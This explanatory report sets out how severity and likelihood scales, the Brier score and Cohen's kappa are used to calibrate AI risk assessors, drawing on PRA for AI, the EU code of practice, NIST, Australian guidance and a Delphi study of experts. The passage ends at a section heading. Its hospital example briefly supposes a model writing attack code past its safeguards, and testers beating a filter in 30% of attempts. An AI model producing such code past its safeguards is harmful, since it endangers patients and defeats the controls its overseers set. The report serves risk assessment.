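# Severity, likelihood and capability scales for calibrating assessors of AI risk

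## What does it mean to calibrate an assessor of AI risk?

An AI risk assessment is a structured judgement about how an AI system could cause harm, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Developers, outside evaluators and regulators use these assessments to decide whether a system is safe enough to release and which safeguards it needs. The assessor who scores the risk is usually a person, but sometimes a language model. Calibrating an assessor means bringing their scores into line with an outside standard, which may be other assessors' scores or later events. Common tools for this are scales with defined levels, tables of AI capabilities and example scenarios.

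Suppose two competent assessors read the same file on a language model that can write working attack code, and must judge whether someone will use it to shut down a hospital's network within a year. One writes "unlikely" and the other writes "possible". They may disagree about how likely the attack is, or both may mean about 5% and use different words for it, or one may be thinking of a week's outage and the other of an hour's. Nobody can tell which from the two words alone. A rubric, meaning a table that defines each level of a scale in words, numbers or examples, can clear up much of the confusion over wording and scope, but it won't remove any disagreement about how likely the attack is.

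### Too few disasters to count

An insurer would settle a dispute like this by counting past events, but for severe harm from AI there are few to count. Suppose one assessor puts the yearly chance that a given advanced model causes a particular disaster at 1 in 1,000. To rule out a chance that high with 95% confidence, an observer would need about 3,000 model-years without the disaster. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, assumed that its obligations would fall on only 5 to 15 companies. If fifteen companies each ran one model, 3,000 model-years would take 200 years, and the models would have changed beyond recognition long before then.

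Engineers who build reactors and spacecraft faced the same shortage. They developed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which analysts break a disaster into a chain of smaller events, estimate how likely each one is from whatever evidence exists, and combine the results. If a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and the emergency pump fails in one out of 100 such breaks, analysts can estimate that the whole sequence will occur about once in 100,000 years, even though nobody has ever seen it.

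The method came to prominence in the Apollo space programme. In nuclear power, the landmark study was WASH-1400, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. Regulators had earlier argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers, so regulators now needed numbers to argue that such an accident was improbable. Critics attacked WASH-1400's numbers, and the Commission rejected part of the findings in 1979. But the study had also traced much of the danger to seemingly minor events, which regulators had neglected in favour of dramatic failures. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 unfolded through such minor events. The Commission later set a benchmark of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years.

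*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI systems in a framework called PRA for AI, and acknowledges that not all of it transfers. An engineer can diagram a power grid as generators, lines and breakers, each with a known or modelled failure rate, but a neural network can't be divided into parts like these. Its behaviour also changes with fine-tuning and new releases, and the system may itself find routes to failure that nobody anticipated. The framework therefore has assessors place each estimate in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, instead of giving a point probability. This seems sensible, but it makes the estimates depend much more on the assessor's judgement and less on data.

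### Likelihood, severity and kinds of scale

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51. It also cites an older formula by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who describe a risk by a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A likelihood means little until the assessors have agreed which scenario they are rating, because an hour's outage at the hospital is far more probable than a week's.

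How ratings can be used depends on the kind of scale behind them. The standard classification, from the psychologist S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), sorts scales by the comparisons that their numbers support. Each type in the table also allows the comparisons in the rows above it. The examples from risk assessment are not Stevens's own.

| Scale | What the numbers support | Example in risk assessment | Summary it allows |
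|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Type of harm: cyber, biological, financial | Most common category |
| Ordinal | Greater or less | "Unlikely", "possible", "likely" | Median |
| Interval | Equal differences | Calendar date of an event | Mean |
| Ratio | Equal ratios, with a true zero | Deaths, euros lost, probability | Statements such as "ten times as many"; logarithms |

Verbal ratings are ordinal. Assessors often number them from 1 to 5 and average the numbers, but Stevens warned that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between levels are unequal. In risk scales, the steps can be very unequal. If level 1 stands for about 10 deaths, level 2 for about 100 and level 3 for about 1,000, then two harms at levels 1 and 3 average to level 2, or about 100 deaths, although the average of 10 and 1,000 is 505.

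Statisticians have never fully accepted the classification. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complained that its users ignore both the early criticisms and decades of later work on data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results. Averaging is easier to defend for a questionnaire, where the steps may be roughly even, than for a scale where each step multiplies the harm by ten.

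PRA for AI uses semi-quantitative assessment, which falls between verbal ratings and full probability models. The assessor picks from a short list of ordered levels, each corresponding to a numerical range, so that "unlikely" might mean between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Touzet and colleagues give the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which officials use to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks on one grid of likelihood and impact.

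In a fully quantitative assessment, analysts give each step of a scenario its own probability distribution and compute a distribution of losses. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe one such project that covers nine kinds of AI-assisted cyber attack. They also caution that numbers, though easier to compare and add up than words, can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to estimate clearly in any form, and for others, such as loss of control over an AI system, there is no relevant history. A band whose upper limit is ten times its lower limit at least shows some of this uncertainty.

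### Two meanings of calibration

People use "calibration" for two different aims, each with its own standard measure. Probability calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the harms to which an assessor gives a 10% chance should occur. Rater agreement is the degree to which assessors give the same case the same score.

For probabilities the usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took the difference between the forecast probability of each possible outcome and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not), squared it, summed over the outcomes and averaged over all forecasts:

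P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Here f is the forecast probability, E is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, i runs over the n occasions and j over the possible outcomes. If a forecaster gives rain a 0.7 chance and it rains, the score for that day is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, which is worst. Many later users count only one of the two outcomes in a yes-or-no question, which halves every figure. In Brier's example, a set of ten forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster with no skill who said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42.

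Brier also compared the stated probabilities with how often it rained in a series of 85 forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. It rained more often when they gave higher probabilities, so their forecasts were informative, but their scale needed adjusting.

Agreement needs a different measure, because two people who score at random will still coincide now and then. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

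κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The term pₒ is the observed share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, so pₒ is 0.85. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so pₑ is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

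Raw agreement overstates assessors' reliability most when the thing they are looking for is rare, as severe AI harm normally is. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example in which two graders of AI output both pass 85 of 100 items, both fail 5, and split on the other 10. They agree 90% of the time, but chance would give 82%, and kappa is only about 0.44. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend measuring agreement on the failures alone when findings are rare, and by that measure these graders reach just 50%. If both graders pass everything, agreement is 100% but kappa is undefined, because its formula divides zero by zero. The same would happen with a panel that puts every risk at the lowest level.

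Even perfect agreement between assessors, a kappa of 1, is no evidence that any of them is right. For example, four assessors, A to D, might judge the same 20 possible harms. Two of the first ten harms and five of the other ten occur within the year.

| Assessor | Probability given to each of the first ten | Probability given to each of the other ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 0.606 |
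| B | 1% | 10% | 0.606 |
| C | 35% | 35% | 0.455 |
| D | 20% | 50% | 0.410 |

A and B agree on every harm, so their kappa is 1, but their estimates are wrong by a factor of twenty on the first ten harms and a factor of five on the rest. Someone who knew nothing and wrote 50% for every harm would have scored 0.5, which is better than either of them. A and B did recognise which group of harms was more dangerous, and that might be enough for a decision that needs only a ranking.

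C and D show the reverse. Seven of the 20 harms happened, which is 35%, so C's figures match the observed frequency, and D's do too. Both have perfect probability calibration on these cases, yet they disagree about every one, and D is much more useful because it can tell the groups apart. An assessor can therefore be well calibrated in this sense while knowing very little about the individual case.

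For AI, the practical difference between the two aims is when they can be checked. An organisation can compute kappa as soon as its assessors submit their scores. To compute a Brier score, it has to wait to see whether the predicted events happen, and catastrophic harms may never happen. Studies can therefore measure assessors' agreement directly, but they have to test probability judgement on other questions that can be answered sooner.

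### What the EU asks of developers

The European Union now expects the companies that build the most advanced models to estimate the likelihood and severity of risks. The Commission released its code of practice on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect the next month, and the Commission planned to enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

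Companies that sign the safety chapter commit to estimating "the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, roughly a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this a major advance on what companies were doing. The comparison is fair, because Touzet and colleagues found that public attempts at risk estimation mostly stopped at measuring what a model can do. Those measurements are an input to a risk estimate, but a regulator can't tell from them how likely or how large the harm is.

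The same article says the requirement "quantifies" probability and severity, but the code's wording is looser, since estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". Its examples range from a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", through a matrix entry that pairs "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", to ranges in per cent and euros. So a developer can meet the format requirement with the same word that caused the trouble over the hospital network. Signatories also promise to use "at least state-of-the-art" estimation methods, and a regulator might argue that words alone fall short of that standard. But Ziosi and colleagues find no specific guidance on how to present these estimates so that they are readable and still convey the uncertainty.

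Probability calibration is a minor part of the code. Developers must leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the code lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the uncertainties that margin should cover. They must also estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest risk tier their existing models have reached, and they may give this estimate as a probability distribution. Unlike a forecast of catastrophe, such an estimate could be checked within a few years, and anyone who kept a record of the estimates could calculate a Brier score for them.

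## How do severity and likelihood rubrics turn a judgement into a level?

PRA for AI has two numerical scales, one for severity and one for likelihood, which Wisakanto and colleagues call intensity rubrics. The assessor estimates how much harm a scenario would do and how probable it is, then looks up the level for each estimate.

### Why words need numbers

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior member of the group that produced the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent put the odds at about 65:35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their odds ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

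Kent's remedy was a table that assigned each phrase a range of probabilities. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6 points; "probable" 75%, give or take about 12; and "almost certainly not" 7%, give or take about 5. Some colleagues resisted, and Kent called them poets because they thought writing about such speculative matters could convey only a general impression.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) later adopted a scale of the same kind. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested whether readers understood the terms as intended. They asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences from the report and give the probability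 each conveyed. In a sentence about heatwaves, about a quarter took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Readers given the IPCC's definitions still gave estimates that differed from them. Other groups' estimates were closer to the definitions when each sentence included the numerical range beside the term.

A larger study, *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014) by Budescu, Por, Broomell and colleagues, compared the two formats among more than 10,000 people across 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, taking "very unlikely" as more probable and "very likely" as less probable. Printing the ranges beside the words brought readers' interpretations closer to the definitions, and the pattern held across the samples.

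These volunteers were interpreting somebody else's estimate, so the experiments are better evidence about how to report a level than about how well assessors choose one. If a risk report shows only a code such as "LL-5", readers may misinterpret it even though it has a definition, as the volunteers did with the IPCC's "very likely". The range should appear next to the code every time.

### Six levels of harm

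Harm Severity Levels (HSLs) run from HSL-1 to HSL-6. Wisakanto and colleagues set the levels in deaths first and then looked for equivalents in money, lost jobs and other kinds of harm. The death thresholds come from a formula built on the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34 and so on):

HSL(n) = Round(F₈ × F₉ × … × Fₙ₊₇)

Here Fₖ is the k-th Fibonacci number, and the result is the upper end of level n and the start of level n + 1. For n = 1, the product has a single term, F₈ = 21, which rounds to 20, so HSL-1 covers 1 to 20 deaths. For n = 2, the product is 21 × 34 = 714, which rounds to 700, so HSL-2 covers 20 to 700 deaths.

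| Level | Name | Deaths, from | Product before rounding | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSL-1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | – | 20 |
| HSL-2 | Tragic | 20 | 21 | 35 |
| HSL-3 | Severe | 700 | 21 × 34 = 714 | 57 |
| HSL-4 | Devastating | 40,000 | 714 × 55 = 39,270 | 88 |
| HSL-5 | Extreme | 3.5 million | 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030 | 143 |
| HSL-6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million | 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320 | – |

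The formula puts the upper limit of HSL-6 at about 117 billion deaths, about fourteen times the world's population, so in practice the top level has no upper limit.

Neighbouring Fibonacci numbers differ by a factor of about 1.6, so each level is about 1.6 times as wide, in ratio terms, as the one below it. Wisakanto and colleagues call this progression superexponential and say it reflects how AI harms can cascade from local incidents to threats to civilisation. It also requires fewer levels than a scale with tenfold steps, which would need nine steps to run from a single death to 500 million.

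The pattern is partly arbitrary. Wisakanto and colleagues started it at the eighth Fibonacci number so that the thresholds would fall at practical sizes. If the sequence started one place earlier, at 13, the upper thresholds would be about 9,300, 510,000 and 45 million deaths, and a catastrophe on the scale of the Second World War would move from the fifth level to the sixth. Nothing known about AI accidents favours one starting point over the other. This isn't a serious fault in a scale meant to make assessors use the same ranges, but the boundaries aren't natural divisions between kinds of disaster.

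### Nine levels of likelihood

Likelihood Levels (LLs) are simpler. From LL-8 down to LL-1, each level covers a tenfold range of probability.

| Level | Probability within the assessment period |
|---|---|
| LL-8 | 1 in 10 or more |
| LL-7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| LL-6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| LL-5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| LL-4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| LL-3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
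| LL-2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| LL-1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| (no level) | 1 in 1 trillion to 1 in 100 million |
| LL-0 | Less than 1 in 1 trillion |

The scale has a gap between LL-1, which stops at 1 in 10⁸, and LL-0, which begins below 1 in 10¹². An assessor who estimates a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰ therefore has no level to choose. Rounding up to LL-1 overstates that probability at least a hundredfold, but it is safer than rounding down to LL-0. The framework reserves LL-0 for things like perpetual motion machines and gives any scenario at that level the lowest possible risk score, however many people it would kill.

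Few assessors should need the bottom of the scale. No record of safe operation could support a probability of 1 in 10 million, so the assessor has to rely on an argument, for instance that the system lacks an ability that the disaster requires. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) points out that such an argument may itself be wrong. If an assessor sees a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of disaster in that case, the total probability is at least 1 in 10,000, which is at least three levels above LL-1.

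Every likelihood also needs a time period. In PRA for AI, assessors choose a period at the start, such as one year or five years, and the LL represents the chance that harm of the stated severity occurs within it. A harm with a 3% chance each year has about a 14% chance over five years, which moves it from LL-7 to LL-8. The number of opportunities matters even more. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations and has ten million conversations a year, a dangerous answer within the year is almost certain, although "one in a million" sounds like LL-3. The framework's reference examples make it easier to mistake the chance per conversation for the chance over the whole period, because many of them, such as dice rolls and poker hands, give the chance per attempt.

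### One scenario from start to finish

This report began with two assessors who disagreed about an AI-assisted attack on a hospital. A larger version of that case shows how the severity and likelihood scales work together. The steps follow *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* by the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, which also produced PRA for AI, but all the figures are invented.

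The assessors first record that they are assessing a language model that the public can use over the internet, with safeguards that should refuse requests for attack code. They set the period to one year. Then they choose an aspect, the framework's term for a feature of the system. The framework groups aspects into capabilities, areas of knowledge, affordances (such as the tools the system can reach) and the parts of society it can harm. The assessors pick knowledge of software engineering.

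To find a scenario, the assessors treat the system's knowledge of software as a bottleneck. They suppose that this knowledge reaches the highest level plausible for the model, hold everything else about the system fixed, and look for harms that become possible. In one possible scenario, a criminal gang with no expert programmers could attack a company that supplies software to ten hospitals. The assessors write this out as a causal chain, which has six elements in PRA for AI.

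| Element | In this scenario |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | Knowledge of software engineering |
| Hazard close to the source | The model writes working attack code despite its safeguards |
| Intermediate steps | The gang breaks into the supplier and reaches the hospitals through its software |
| Propagation operator (how the risk spreads or grows) | Targeted misuse |
| Hazard close to the harm | Ten emergency departments lose their computer systems for two weeks |
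| Terminal aspect (where the harm lands) | Patients' bodies; the harm is preventable deaths |

Assessors can also trace the chain backwards from the deaths, working out what would have to go wrong first. This way they can find routes that the forward search missed, such as a faulty update that the model wrote for an honest customer.

To estimate severity, suppose each hospital normally admits 100 emergency patients a day. Over two weeks the outage would affect 14,000 people. If it killed an extra 0.5% of them, 70 people would die, which is HSL-2. The 0.5% is a guess, but any figure from about 0.15% to 5% gives between 20 and 700 deaths, which is still HSL-2. Two assessors whose guesses differ by a factor of ten could therefore easily agree on the level.

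For likelihood, the assessors estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

1. A gang tries to use the model against the supplier within the year and gets past its safeguards: 5%.
2. Given that, the gang breaks in and reaches all ten hospitals: 5%.
3. Given that, the hospitals stay offline for two weeks: 8%.

The product is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. If an outage of that length nearly always kills between 20 and 700 people, the scenario is HSL-2 at LL-5. The assessors may add a second entry for a worse outcome on the same chain. If 2% of such outages killed more than 700 people, that outcome would have a probability of 1 in 250,000, which is HSL-3 at LL-3.

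Test results can inform the estimate for a step, but they are seldom the step's probability. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, and the paper treats this figure as partial evidence. A gang can try more than once, and if attempts were independent, a gang that made ten would have a 97% chance of getting past the filter at least once. The probability of the first step would then depend almost entirely on whether any gang chose this target.

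Finally, the assessors write down their reasons. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment's *The PRA for AI Workbook Tool* describes a spreadsheet for this, with an entry log for each scenario. The log should hold the chain, the assumptions, the quality of the evidence, the known uncertainties and possible biases, the two levels, and how far the result depends on the main assumptions. Here the assessors would note that their first figure is the weakest, since it rests on a guess about criminals' plans, and that the scenario would rise to LL-6 if that figure passed 25%. A reviewer who disagrees can then challenge the 5% directly, which would not be possible if the assessors had written only "unlikely".

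### How bands widen along a chain

The assessors above had a single figure for each step, but often they will have only a band. All three steps fall in LL-7, between 1% and 10%, so the product can be as low as 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in a million, and as high as 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. This range covers three levels, LL-3 to LL-5. Multiplying n steps that each have a tenfold range gives a 10ⁿ-fold range, so with six steps the highest possible result is a million times the lowest.

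The product reaches these outer limits only if every step sits at the same end of its band. If each true value is instead equally likely to lie anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, independently of the others, the product lands in the middle level, LL-4, two times out of three, and in LL-3 and LL-5 one time out of six each. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because an assessor who underrates criminals will tend to set both the first and the second step too low.

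Breaking a scenario into steps gives assessors smaller questions, some of which have evidence behind them, and shows which guess is weakest. But every extra step that rests on judgement alone makes the result more uncertain, so a step is worth adding only if somebody knows something about it.

Rounding to a level too early adds error. An assessor who puts each step in LL-7 and then uses the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale, about 3.2%, gets a product of roughly 1 in 32,000, which is in LL-4, one level below the result from the original figures. PRA for AI allows assessors to assign levels to individual steps as well as to the whole scenario, so they could do either calculation. It is better to multiply the estimates first and choose a level only at the end.

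The probability of each step must also be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Suppose the chance that these ten hospitals go offline for two weeks in a given year, from any cause, is 1 in 1,000. An assessor who mistakenly used that figure for the third step, instead of the 8% that applies once the gang is inside, would get 1 in 400,000 for the scenario and rate it LL-3 instead of LL-5.

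### Two government scales

PRA for AI's scales extend unusually far towards rare events. The scales that government bodies use for information systems and for their own AI projects put most of their levels among fairly common events.

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) sets out the US standards agency's method for assessing risks to information systems. It rates both likelihood and impact on five levels, from "very low" to "very high", each with a range of scores: 0–4, 5–20, 21–79, 80–95 and 96–100. The top impact level is defined as multiple severe or catastrophic effects on an organisation, individuals or the nation, without specifying a number of deaths.

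NIST explains in a footnote that its likelihood is a score, "not likelihood in the strict sense of the term", although the scores look like percentages. The FAIR Institute, which promotes its own quantitative method, quotes this footnote in *Fixing NIST 800-30* and objects to the table NIST uses to combine assessors' ratings of how likely an attack is to begin and how likely it is to do damage once begun. The table combines two "high" ratings into "high". If the scores were percentages, the product would lie between 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% and 0.95 × 0.95 = 90%, and the midpoint, 77%, is only "moderate".

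If NIST's scores shouldn't be multiplied, they add little to the verbal ratings, because an assessor can't check a score of 80 against anything. The likelihood levels in PRA for AI are at least meant as probabilities, so arithmetic applies to them, and somebody can check them later if the events are common enough.

Australia's scale, by contrast, is specifically for AI. The Digital Transformation Agency has given federal agencies until 15 December 2026 to implement the requirement to assess the impact of AI uses covered by Australia's policy. The consequence table in the *Appendix* to its guidance has five levels, from "insignificant" to "severe", for each of eight kinds of risk, including discrimination, privacy breaches and damage to public confidence in the government. The table defines every level in words. For example, it defines "moderate" discrimination as "moderate levels of discrimination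 leading to noticeable harm", which is close to circular.

In the hospital scenario, an official could defend rating seventy deaths as "major", which the table describes as significant public harm with potentially lasting damage, or as "severe", which means widespread and profound harm to broad segments of the public. Some of the descriptions also mix the harm with the response to it. Discrimination is "insignificant" partly because somebody finds and fixes the problem before it hurts anyone, so the official has to predict how well the agency will react before rating how bad the problem is.

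The wording matters because the rating decides how much work follows. An official who rates every risk low can seek approval after four sections of the form, but a single medium rating means completing all twelve. An official in a hurry therefore has a reason to choose the milder rating, and words like "limited" are vague enough to allow it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment* counters this by requiring officials to choose the higher rating when they are unsure or disagree, and by making the highest rating for any risk the overall one. PRA for AI similarly has teams keep the highest estimate that survives discussion. Both rules guard against complacency, but they make probability estimates somewhat less calibrated, since assessors who always round up will predict more harm than occurs.

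The Australian table has the advantage of covering harms that are hard to count. A demeaning stereotype in a government chatbot has no death toll, so a scale that starts at one death gives little help to the official who must rate it.

Likelihood is easier to compare. A pilot version of the Australian tool, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence rating advice*, gave percentages for five levels, from "rare" (less than 5%) to "almost certain" (91% and above). The table below places six probabilities on all three scales, treating NIST's scores as percentages despite the footnote.

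| Probability | PRA for AI | NIST | Australian pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | LL-8 | Very high | Almost certain |
| 50% | LL-8 | Moderate | Possible |
| 15% | LL-8 | Low | Unlikely |
| 3% | LL-7 | Very low | Rare |
| 1 in 5,000 | LL-5 | Very low | Rare |
| 1 in 20 million | LL-1 | Very low | Rare |

The government scales separate the first three probabilities and merge the last three, and PRA for AI does the opposite. Which is better depends on the harm. An agency whose benefits system may wrongly reject applicants needs to know whether the probability is 15% or 98%. For a disaster that could kill millions, 3% and 1 in 20 million call for completely different decisions, so a scale that puts both under "rare" can't guide the choice.

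### Are the bands too broad?

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that broad, fixed bands guard against false precision and spare assessors the exhausting work of setting their own margin of error for every estimate. Saving that work matters because the framework aims to cover many kinds of risk instead of studying a few in depth. Its motto is that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. They also argue that decisions about the largest catastrophes rarely depend on the exact figure, because even a probability far below 1% can mean an enormous expected loss.

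Broad bands can hide real differences between risks. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise scaling policies, in which AI developers set out the safeguards they will add as their models become more capable, for sorting complicated risks into "overly simplified buckets" that reveal little about how severe a risk is. Their own method, PRA for AI, has more buckets, but some are very large. It gives the same severity level, HSL-4, to a disaster that kills 50,000 people and one that kills 3 million, and the same likelihood level, LL-8, to a 12% chance and a 95% chance.

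Converting a probability to a level loses information. This matters most when a developer wants to know whether a safeguard works, which is one of the uses Wisakanto and colleagues propose for the framework. Suppose a new filter cuts the chance of some disaster from 9% to 1.8%. That is an 80% reduction, but the level stays at LL-7. Another filter cuts a different risk from 1.1% to 0.9%, a reduction of only about 18%, but the level falls from LL-7 to LL-6. A manager who saw only the levels would fund the second filter, even though the first reduces risk far more.

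Broad bands are defensible when estimates are little more than guesses, because the gap between 9% and 1.8% may then be noise. They are harder to defend when assessors have test results that can show an improvement of that size. Assessors can record both a band and a number, since the entry log already has room for the reasoning behind each level. They can write "about 1 in 5,000, perhaps 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500" beside LL-5, and readers can use whichever they need.

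## Is the same severity level equally bad for deaths, money and lost rights?

A rubric that puts several kinds of harm on one level treats them as equally bad. If 700 deaths and $7 billion of damage are both the threshold for HSL-3, the rubric implies that one death is as bad as $10 million of damage, even if its makers never meant to set a price. Dividing one threshold by another gives the exchange rate for any two kinds of harm on the same level.

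### The exchange rates in PRA for AI

For each level, the table shows Wisakanto and colleagues' figures for damage and for people out of work for a year or more, divided by the number of deaths at that level.

| Level | Deaths, from | Damage, from | Damage per death | Job losses, from | Job losses per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSL-1 | 1 | $10 million | $10 million | 300 | 300 |
| HSL-2 | 20 | $200 million | $10 million | 6,000 | 300 |
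| HSL-3 | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million | 200,000 | 286 |
| HSL-4 | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million | 12 million | 300 |
| HSL-5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million | 15,000 | 0.004 |
| HSL-6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | $0.8 million | Most humans can't earn a living | – |

At four of the six levels, the ratio is $10 million per death, close to the values US regulators use to weigh a safety rule's cost against the deaths it would prevent. For jobs, the ratio is mostly about 300 year-long job losses per death. Together, these ratios value a year of unemployment at about $33,000, which is at least a plausible annual wage.

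Two entries look like mistakes. At $10 million per death, HSL-4 should start at $400 billion of damage, ten times the printed figure. HSL-5 should start at about a billion people out of work, but the table gives 15,000, which is far below the 12 million for HSL-4. The low damage figure for HSL-6 is probably deliberate, because that rate would give $5 quadrillion, roughly ten times the world's household wealth.

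Both apparent mistakes are in the third version of the paper. As of August 2025, the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment's published list of planned updates to the workbook didn't include a revised severity table. Assessors should check these two cells in their own copy before using them.

An event can get a different severity level when rated by damage instead of deaths. Hurricane Katrina killed about 1,400 to 1,800 people, by different counts, and caused about $125 billion of damage at 2005 prices. That makes it HSL-3 by deaths but HSL-4 by dollars. Wisakanto and colleagues list it as a reference example for HSL-3. An assessor who compared a $125 billion cyberattack with Katrina would therefore rate it one level lower than an assessor who looked up the dollar figure. If the damage threshold for HSL-4 were $400 billion, both methods would give HSL-3.

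### The study of 272 experts

The largest attempt so far to score many AI risks on one severity scale is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions.

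The study covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, and the number with relevant expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts.

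The rubric defined each level for ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, discrimination, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. For example, catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses.

Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. The five risks with the highest mean severity were these:

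| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (AI races) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

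Mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe also stayed above 10% for environmental harm (12%) and for inequality and unemployment (11%), and it didn't fall below 5% for any risk. Mean severity is a poor guide to the worst outcomes, since the first two risks in the table have the same mean but their chances of catastrophe differ by five percentage points.

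The experts also rated who was exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. They considered AI users and the wider public most vulnerable, and among industries they chose information, finance and national security. They put most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies.

The paper's text doesn't include figures for how far the severity ratings moved between rounds, although the data are public. In the comments, one expert reported raising the scores for competitive dynamics after reading others' comments, reasoning that companies under pressure might cut corners on safety. Another kept their earlier estimates for overreliance on AI, reasoning that a single court case spoiled by a lawyer's AI-invented citations could easily cost $10,000, the upper limit of "negligible". According to Saeri and colleagues, the experts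 who rated severity disagreed most about how much probability to assign to catastrophe.

### What the experts counted as a catastrophe

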